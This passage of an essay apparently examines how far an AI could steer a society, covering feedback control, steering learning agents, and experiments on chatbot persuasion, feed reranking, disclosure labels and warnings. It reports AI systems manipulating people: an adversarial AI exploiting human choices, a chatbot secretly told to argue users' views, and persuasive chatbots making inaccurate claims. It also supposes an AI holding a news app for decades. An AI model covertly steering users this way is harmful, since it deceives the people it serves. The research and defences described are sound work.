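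People's reactions could also reverse a policy's effect. If people came to see a vaccination campaign as manipulation, each new advertisement might lower the vaccination rate. A government that still believed advertisements raised the rate would run more of them as the rate fell further below its target, but one that checked whether they were raising or lowering the rate could stop.

Checking doesn't help if the response changes faster than the actor can measure it. Suppose a lever works at half the expected strength and its direction reverses every round. An actor who relies on the last direction it saw will push the wrong way every time, and the gap to its target will grow by half each round. If the actor instead assumes the direction never changes, the gap will alternately halve and grow by half, shrinking by a quarter every two rounds.

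### How central banks steer expectations

Economists borrowed feedback control from engineering after the Second World War. Chatelain and Ralf describe how A. W. Phillips, an electrical engineer and the namesake of the Phillips curve, built a model of the economy from water-filled glass tubes. In 1954 he warned that some policies could cause unwanted fluctuations or even make a stable economy unstable.

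A model from the economist John Taylor shows how little a central bank may need to know to control inflation. Each period, the gap between inflation and its target is multiplied by 1 − *c*(*F* − 1), where *F* is how many points the bank raises interest rates for each extra point of inflation, and *c* is how strongly inflation responds to the cost of borrowing after subtracting inflation. If *c* is 0.5, the gap grows by about 10% each period with the Federal Reserve's estimated *F* before 1980 (0.81), and shrinks by about a quarter with its estimated *F* after 1987 (1.53). The bank doesn't have to know *c* exactly, because any *F* above 1 shrinks the gap as long as *c*(*F* − 1) stays below 2.

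Central banks also steer by announcing what they intend to do. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve until 2014, wrote in Brookings' *Inaugurating a new blog* that monetary policy is "98 percent talk and only two percent action". In September 2026, for example, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point. Brooks (2026), in *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, read its projections as a sign of similar rises in each of the next two quarters. Suppose a lender prices a two-year loan by the average rate it expects over those two years. The September rise alone, if it lasted, would add 0.25 points. With the two further rises, the average goes up by 0.66 points, so most of the effect comes from rises that haven't happened yet. (This assumes that the lender had expected none of them.)

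When a central bank forecasts its own interest rate, people's reactions strengthen the policy, and the bank can make the forecast come true. But the bank loses some freedom to change course. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, dropped this "forward guidance" from his first policy statement (Daly, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, 2026). He argues that it commits the bank to a particular policy and that markets have come to depend on it too much (ABC News, *New Fed chair Warsh under pressure to clarify views on inflation*, 2026). In July the bank left its own rate unchanged, but market rates rose after his press conference and made mortgages more expensive.

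Clark Center Forum's *Clearer communications* (2026) attributes the trouble to investors not knowing how the bank would react to economic news. Warsh wanted to learn from movements in the bond market, but investors first needed him to explain how the bank would react. A steerer who uses people's expectations as a measurement can find that they mostly reflect guesses about the steerer.

In August, Warsh called the 2% inflation target "firm" and "fixed" and explained more of his thinking, which investors received better. Inflation was then 3.7%, and he counted 65 months of elevated inflation (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*). A central bank can therefore miss its target for more than five years even with a measurable target, a strong policy tool and constant feedback. Inflation might have been higher without the bank's efforts, and war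 in the Middle East had raised energy prices.

### Continuous experiments on users

An online platform can measure and correct much faster than a central bank. Large websites routinely show different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that does best. A platform can run many such experiments at once and start new ones every day, while the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year.

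Large groups also make the measurements precise. Suppose half of all users click on a story. With 1,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2.2 percentage points. With a million in each, it is 0.07 points, so the platform can detect effects far too small for any user to notice.

A platform can also keep a small random group on the old version for months. If users get used to a change and its effect fades, the difference between the groups will shrink, and the platform can try something else without knowing why users reacted as they did. However, the comparison misses reactions that spread to both groups, such as a loss of trust in the platform after a newspaper report.

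### An AI that steered choices in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AIs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. For each task, they first trained a neural network to imitate how people normally behaved. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second AI, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

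In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose a particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could only control when each reward was available. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary typically rewarded the target early, then used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it.

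In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the shapes without information about how each person was doing. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a participant could invest up to 20 units, the researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary set the repayment. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid a lot at first to win people's trust, then repaid less, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid random amounts. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, significantly reduced the difference between them.

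The adversaries used feedback in the first and last tasks, but they also relied on a model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on a simple learning algorithm against simulated people, who chose the target square 58.1% of the time. With the adversary trained on human data, the same simulated people chose it 76.4% of the time. The adversary with the wrong model still shifted choices in the right direction, but by less than a third as much.

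These are small effects on choices that hardly mattered to the participants, who earned 40 cents plus a cent per reward or unit. The adversary controlled everything they saw in the task, and nobody warned them. It steered people one at a time, so the experiments don't show that an AI could steer a population whose members talk to each other.

### Steering agents that learn

Theorists have studied what happens when the people or programs being steered learn from experience. Sellers on sites such as Amazon and Airbnb already use algorithms to make decisions, as Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, and the owner of a marketplace might try to exploit how those algorithms learn.

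Imagine a marketplace owner who can make each month generous or harsh for a seller. The seller can expand, carry on as before, or move to a rival site for the month.

| | Seller expands | Seller carries on | Seller moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous month | Seller +0.1, owner 0 | Seller 0, owner −2 | Seller −1, owner −2 |
| Harsh month | Seller −1, owner 0 | Seller 0, owner +2 | Seller +1, owner −2 |

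An owner that mixes generous and harsh months at random in a fixed proportion can't make a profit. A seller who knows the proportion will carry on only if at least half the months are generous, and then the generous months cost the owner at least as much as the harsh ones bring in.

But suppose the seller always picks the option that would have earned the most in total so far. The owner makes the first 50 months generous and the next 50 harsh. After the generous months, expanding has a total of +5, carrying on has 0 and moving has −50. The seller keeps expanding for five harsh months, until the total for expanding falls to zero, and then carries on for the other 45. Moving would now be better every month, but its total is still negative because of the generous months. The owner makes a profit of 90.

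The seller ends with zero and has no regret in the usual technical sense, because sticking to any single option throughout would not have earned more. But it has swap regret, meaning it would have earned more by replacing one of its options with another every time it chose that option. If it had moved instead of carrying on each month, wherever it carried on, it would have earned 45 more.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that nobody can exploit a learner without swap regret in this way. In the long run, the owner gains no more by changing tactics than by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. The owner can still influence the learner through the choice of that fixed strategy.

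This protection can fail when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an owner may be able to manipulate a group of sellers even if each has no swap regret. The sellers could protect themselves by sharing secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share. The paper also gives algorithms that work without sharing, but they require a calculation that becomes impractical in large games. It proves that no fast general method exists unless a standard assumption about hard problems is false.

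Researchers have also studied steering people with payments. The results depend on whether the target is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. Suppose a group of friends would all prefer a new messaging app, but nobody wants to switch first. A sponsor could pay each of them a little to switch and promise compensation if the others don't follow. Once they have all switched, they have reason to stay, and the sponsor no longer has to pay much.

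*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proved that this can work on any players who have no regret in the usual sense, even if the sponsor doesn't know how they learn. In simple games, the average payment per round and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so sixteen times as many rounds would halve them. But the total cost keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. The sponsor also has to know the players' interests well enough to design the payments.

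If the target is not an equilibrium, people will drift away from it when the payments stop. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations, notes that the steerer must keep paying in this case. So a steerer who wants people to act against their own interests needs lasting resources more than a better forecast.

Foresight can still make steering much more effective. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a language model controlled the precision of the information that other simulated agents received, and those agents also learned from one another's choices. A planner that took this social learning into account influenced opinion far more than one that considered only the immediate effect. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), the steerer can work out how agents learn while steering them, but the method assumes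 the steerer already has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one, and nobody has such a list for human societies.

### Where feedback fails

Late measurements can turn a good policy into a harmful one. Suppose the city knows exactly how many cars each £1 keeps away, but each month it adjusts the charge using the previous month's traffic count. Starting from two months at 20,000 cars above the target, traffic falls to the target, then to 20,000 below it for two months. It then returns to the target and rises to 20,000 above it again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Changing the charge by half as much each time makes the swings die out.

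Small steps also help when measurements are noisy, but they close the gap more slowly. If the traffic count is usually wrong by 3,000 cars and the city tries to close the whole measured gap every month, it will usually miss the target by 3,000. If it closes a fifth of the measured gap each month, its typical miss will eventually fall to about 1,000, but halving the original gap will take three months.

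Feedback can keep even an unstable outcome near its target. In the example of a political party whose forecast errors double every two months, a gap between the party's support and the target would grow by 41% a month. A campaign that measured support monthly could still shrink the gap if each push removed more than 41% of it, without forecasting the following year. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* compares this to an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Another commenter points out that the actor has to stay in contact with the system, and that opponents who measure and react faster could cancel its pushes even if they were much less intelligent.

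Wars and revolutions are harder because they are rare and nobody can undo them. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of war each year, and a new policy halves it. The chance of 50 years without a war would be 78% with the policy and 61% without it, so even 50 years of peace would be weak evidence that the policy worked. The government could track warning signs such as border clashes, but it would then need to forecast how changing those signs would affect the risk of war.

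Some targets, such as loyalty, can't be measured directly. If a dictator punishes towns that score low on loyalty surveys, the scores will rise and the dictator will stop correcting course, even if real loyalty is still falling. This is an example of Campbell's law, which says that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more it tends to be distorted. More frequent surveys wouldn't help, because people would still have a reason to fake their answers.

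Side effects cause trouble even when the actor measures its main target well. The city's charge might push traffic into the suburbs, where nobody counts cars. Chatelain and Ralf cite the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a government needs as many policy instruments as it has targets. The engineer Rudolf Kalman later showed that one instrument can sometimes control several targets, but at different times. The worst side effects for the actor may be slow ones, such as a loss of trust that becomes visible only after years of apparently successful small interventions.

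### How much foresight different goals need

| Goal | What the actor has to predict | How far feedback can replace forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traffic or inflation near a target | The direction and rough size of the effect, until the next useful measurement | Mostly |
| Move people to a new equilibrium | Whether the new pattern will sustain itself | Largely, if the actor can keep pushing until people settle |
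| Hold people in a pattern they would rather leave | How much pressure this takes and whether resources will last | Largely, but only while the pressure continues |
| Win an election on a fixed date | The effect of the campaign by that date | Partly, because polls allow only a few corrections |
| Start or prevent a particular war | The effect of an action nobody has tried in the same situation | Very little |
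| Bring about a particular society in 50 years | Decades of reactions and side effects | Mostly if the actor stays in control, otherwise hardly at all |

An actor with a distant goal can therefore use lasting control in place of a long-range forecast. Hari Seldon needed a forecast covering centuries because he would not live to correct his plan. An AI with a goal 50 years away could correct its course every week if it controlled a country's main news app, but it would have to keep that control for all 50 years, and people could notice what it was doing at any point in that time.

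## How far has AI been shown to move opinions and choices?

An actor that measures and corrects still needs a way to influence people. AI can do this directly by talking to people one at a time or by choosing what they see on social media. Researchers have measured both effects in randomised experiments. A single persuasive conversation can shift opinions by several points, but most of the shift fades within months, and few people have such conversations unless somebody pays them to. Changing a social media feed affects everybody who uses it, usually by a small amount.

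### Conversations before three elections

The best-known election experiments come from a December 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale about two months before the 2024 election. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and use facts, and it had information about which candidate the person preferred. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

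A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards Trump by 2.3 points, according to one of the researchers in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, or by 1.51 points, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Similar experiments in 2025 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

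The 3.9-point shift is movement on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris, so it doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Somebody who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland switched when asked how they would vote that day. But these were survey answers, and people may vote differently.

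Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later, which they take as evidence that such shifts do not vanish at once. The effect also depended heavily on facts or apparent facts. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using them, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

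Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested far more versions of a chatbot in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average version shifted opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to that shift.

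| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Different training by the developer, for two versions of GPT-4o of equal size | 3.5 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
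| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

Model size therefore mattered less than training and instructions. With the second model's help, a language model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to persuade people may not need to own one of the largest models.

Information about the person made little difference to how persuasive the chatbots were. They received people's initial opinions, their reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. An AI that could forecast each voter's behaviour would know much more, and might use that knowledge better. But these results give no reason to expect that knowing people well makes arguments much more effective.

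Making the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

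*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pair of experiments, also found little benefit from tailoring but, unlike the research above, found no clear benefit from conversation. The experiments used GPT-4 to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on teachers expressing political opinions in class. Some participants read a general message, and others read one tailored to them. A third group argued with the model over six turns, and a fourth had a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Each method moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.

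Differences in the number of facts might explain the disagreement. In the British experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Argyle and colleagues found that the core arguments were much the same in all their conditions, so people may have learned little more from the conversations than from the single message.

### Expert persuaders, donations and petitions

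Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying its replies, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

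The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it sent 294 words within a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The people it talked to were bad at noticing errors, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

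What people do may matter more than what they think to anyone trying to steer a society. The same researchers let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while one with professional fundraisers, whose company had collected for the charity for seven years, raised it by 6.6 pence.

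*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

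In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was the most effective of the chatbots' eight strategies for changing opinions and the least effective for getting petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign might gain more by getting its supporters to vote than by converting opponents, and measuring only opinions would not reveal this. However, signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the researchers didn't measure votes.

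These effects also fade. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters recontacted participants in their opinion experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the charity experiment made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect.

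### Persuasion in everyday use

All of these experiments put people into a conversation about a subject the researchers had chosen. A company that secretly wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise the subject, or risk annoying them by raising it first.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot service. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. Then 3,160 of them continued for another eight weeks and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group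 used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everybody $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect on the overall measure of opinion (one-sided p = 0.025). The one-point change in support for the payment could easily be due to chance.

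This is partly because people rarely raised subjects that let the chatbot bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. They had chosen basic income because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. Elections come up less often. In late September 2026, only 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

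Rarity explains only part of the weak result, because Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the hidden arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, yet their opinions moved no further. The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark may persuade less than a full discussion.

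A determined company could push harder than the researchers did, since they kept the chatbot restrained to avoid arousing suspicion and changed only its instructions, not its training. Even so, its users were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. The study's design also made persuasion easier in some ways, because most Americans have no firm opinion on basic income and the researchers paid people to keep talking.

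### Changing the feed

The owner of a social media feed can try to influence users without conversing with them, by reordering everyone's posts at once, much as a search engine can rearrange its results. Users may not notice. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, researchers showed some users posts in chronological order, hid reshared posts from others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

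More recent experiments have found effects by selecting posts by content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of the participants reported no change in their experience of X.

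A longer experiment had similarly small results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some methods promoted posts that appealed to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two or three years of growth. But the methods had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news or on their support for political violence.

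The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, partly because people who write posts would adapt to what the new ranking rewarded. A small experiment can't measure this reaction, which would help the steerer.

Those experiments changed feelings about the parties, while another changed views on policy. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction but didn't change party loyalties. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift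 of that size would take someone from the exact middle of the population to a point where 55% are less conservative than they are.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may help explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect, since switching an algorithm off doesn't show the influence it has already had. A temporary change to a feed could therefore have lasting effects if it changed whom people chose to follow.

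### From one person to a population

A simple calculation gives the effect of persuasive conversations on a whole group:

average change = share of people reached × shift in each person × share of the shift that lasts.

Suppose a tenth of opposing voters have one conversation, each moves by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that shift lasts a month. The group's average will then have moved by 0.1 × 3.9 × 1/3 = 0.13 points after a month. If half of them took part, it would have moved by 0.65 points. Rand points out that reaching that many people is the hard part.

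Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In a survey experiment, a conversation had raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points, and 5 of those points remained a month later. If the advertisement reached 130 million Americans and they responded in the same way, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would change their minds.

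They estimated that this would cost $48 to $74 per vote, depending on how a campaign found people to talk to, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But the comparison assumes that conversations work as well in real life as in a survey, while video advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey. The median expert they consulted put the figure for advertisements at 14%. At that rate, a vote would cost about $7 through video advertisements, far less than through a chatbot.

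Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point, but that shifts of this size matter a great deal in a close race. In a state with two million adults, the advertisement for the chatbot would change about 880 people's minds at the same response rate. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, they could overturn a lead of up to about 1,760 votes, because each switch changes the margin by two.

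Better forecasts could help a campaign choose close states, but they wouldn't raise the 880. To raise it, the campaign would need more people to respond, more persuasive conversations, or effects that lasted longer.

Hidden persuasion was about a tenth as effective per person as an open conversation, but it could reach everybody who used the chatbot, without advertisements. If half of a country's voters used one assistant, and secret instructions moved their support for a policy by one point, as in the basic income experiment, national support would move by half a point. By contrast, the advertisement changed the minds of only 0.04% of the people who saw it. The one-point estimate is very uncertain, though, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where more people have already made up their minds.

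Repetition could matter even more than reach, depending on how the effects add up. The next table compares the average change among all opposing voters a month after a single conversation with the change a month after the last of twelve monthly ones. It assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. In the fourth column, two-thirds of the remaining effect fades each month, while in the last column, a third of each shift is permanent.

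| Share who take part | Shift from each conversation | One conversation | Twelve, with continued fading | Twelve, with a third permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 3.9 points | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 points | 0.65 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 10 points | 1.7 | 2.5 | 20 |

The September 2026 follow-up suggests that the actual fading falls between the last two columns. About 14% of the original effect remained after 5 to 10 months, compared with the less than 1% expected at five months if fading continued and the 33% expected if a third of the effect were permanent.

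The larger totals assume that later conversations work as well as the first, and the little evidence available doesn't support that. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. But that chatbot made brief remarks, and many users saw only one or two of them. None of these experiments gave people a long political conversation every month for a year, so no one yet knows how much a trusted assistant would influence willing users by regularly discussing politics with them.

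## How do people, institutions and rival AIs adapt to being steered?

If an assistant argued for one party every month for a year, its users, the other parties and the press would have plenty of time to notice. How quickly and completely people respond when somebody exploits their behaviour depends on the setting. Researchers have measured these responses best in the stock market, where people have unusually strong reasons to respond.

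### Stock-market patterns after publication

Economists have found many patterns in share prices that a trader could exploit. For example, shares in companies that invest heavily have tended to do worse than others. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 such patterns before and after academic journals published them. For each pattern, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

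| Period | Average monthly return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% | |
| Between those years and publication | 0.432% | −26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | −58% |

These are regression estimates, but the simple averages for the last two periods (0.402% and 0.264%) are similar.

Some of the original return was luck, because researchers who try many patterns tend to publish the ones that happened to do well. Luck should disappear once the original data end, so it explains at most the 26% fall. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least another 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the papers. Even so, 42% of the original return remained over an average of 13 years after publication.

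Trading costs help explain why so much of the return was left. Suppose a pattern is worth 0.6% a month and exploiting it costs 0.25%. Traders will compete the return down to about 0.25% and then stop, because going further would lose them money. Consistent with this, returns fell more when the shares were cheap to trade. After publication, people also traded the shares more and bet relatively more against those the pattern predicted would do badly.

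Later studies also find that the patterns fade, but they differ on why. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the share due to luck at only 10% to 15%, which leaves more of the fall to real changes in the market. But the papers may not have caused those changes. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns, and compared the results with 200 published patterns. After the years originally studied, the published patterns kept 53% of their returns and the computer's patterns kept 51%. Traders may have found the patterns for themselves, or papers about one pattern may have led them to similar ones, since the computer search turned up many of the same themes as the journals.

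The same search shows that a pattern in public accounts can last for more than twenty years, even though anyone who notices it could make money from it. Returns on the strongest themes in data from 1963 to 1980 did not fall, on average, between 1981 and 2004. After that, they fell to about 40% of their original level, which other researchers have attributed to the internet as well as to academic papers.

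### An AI that used up its own advantage

Patterns can fade much faster when AIs do the trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked the founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi whether it could multiply its money by as much again in the next seven months. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. This is one founder's account of one small market, but trades that exploit a pricing mistake also tend to correct it. If a contract worth 60 cents sells for 50, buying it pushes the price up towards 60.

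Adaptation is strong in markets because anyone who notices a pricing mistake can profit by trading on it. A few well-funded traders can also correct a price for everybody, even if nobody else understands what was wrong with it.

Voters, by contrast, have little financial reason to check whether a campaign is misleading them. Suppose a voter would gain $5,000 if the better party won, and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Seeing through a misleading campaign is then worth half a cent to that voter, less than the value of a minute spent checking. A voter who does see through it also changes only one vote. Similarly, a reader who notices that a news app is slanted can switch to another, but the app's other readers will keep using it.

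Many people check for steering out of curiosity or a sense of duty, and rival parties, journalists and regulators have professional reasons to look. An electorate therefore depends on relatively few people to detect steering and then persuade everyone else to care, whereas a trader who finds a mispriced share can act on it without persuading anyone.

### Warnings and labels

The simplest way to help people resist is to tell them what is happening. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people weakens persuasion, using 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

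| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content came from an AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably made no difference because 98% to 99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Labels don't seem to make written messages less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI's arguments about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written them, others that a human expert had, and nearly all believed what they were told. Both groups' opinions moved by about the same amount.

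Disclosing the chatbot's aim worked much better and also made people more willing to punish the campaign behind it. But someone steering people secretly won't disclose their aim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a campaign could disclose a false one.

A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the steerer's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side their chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. A school or newspaper could therefore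 help protect people without knowing which chatbots were biased, although the effect might wear off as people got used to the warning.

Warning people about an AI's bias has failed to protect their opinions from its influence when the AI helps them write. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own opinions moved towards it. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence, and warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar, earlier experiment with 1,506 people. Mor Naaman worked on both studies.

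One possible explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot, while a suggested sentence becomes part of what they are saying. In the British experiment, people who knew the chatbot's aim reported more counterarguing. By contrast, *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI come up with fewer ideas of their own and spend more of their effort judging and developing the AI's. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has compared chatbots and writing suggestions using the same issue and the same warning.

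### How users can change what an algorithm learns

People can also respond by changing the data that a platform learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied how large an organised group must be for this to work. Suppose a site for freelancers trains software to recognise skills from people's CVs. Members of a group all add the same unusual symbol to their CVs and list the same skill, such as database design. If the plan works, the software will credit anyone who uses the symbol with that skill.

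Let α be the group's share of all users, and ξ the share of ordinary CVs that would contain the symbol anyway. If the software makes the best possible predictions from its data, the chance that adding the symbol to a CV produces the chosen skill is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

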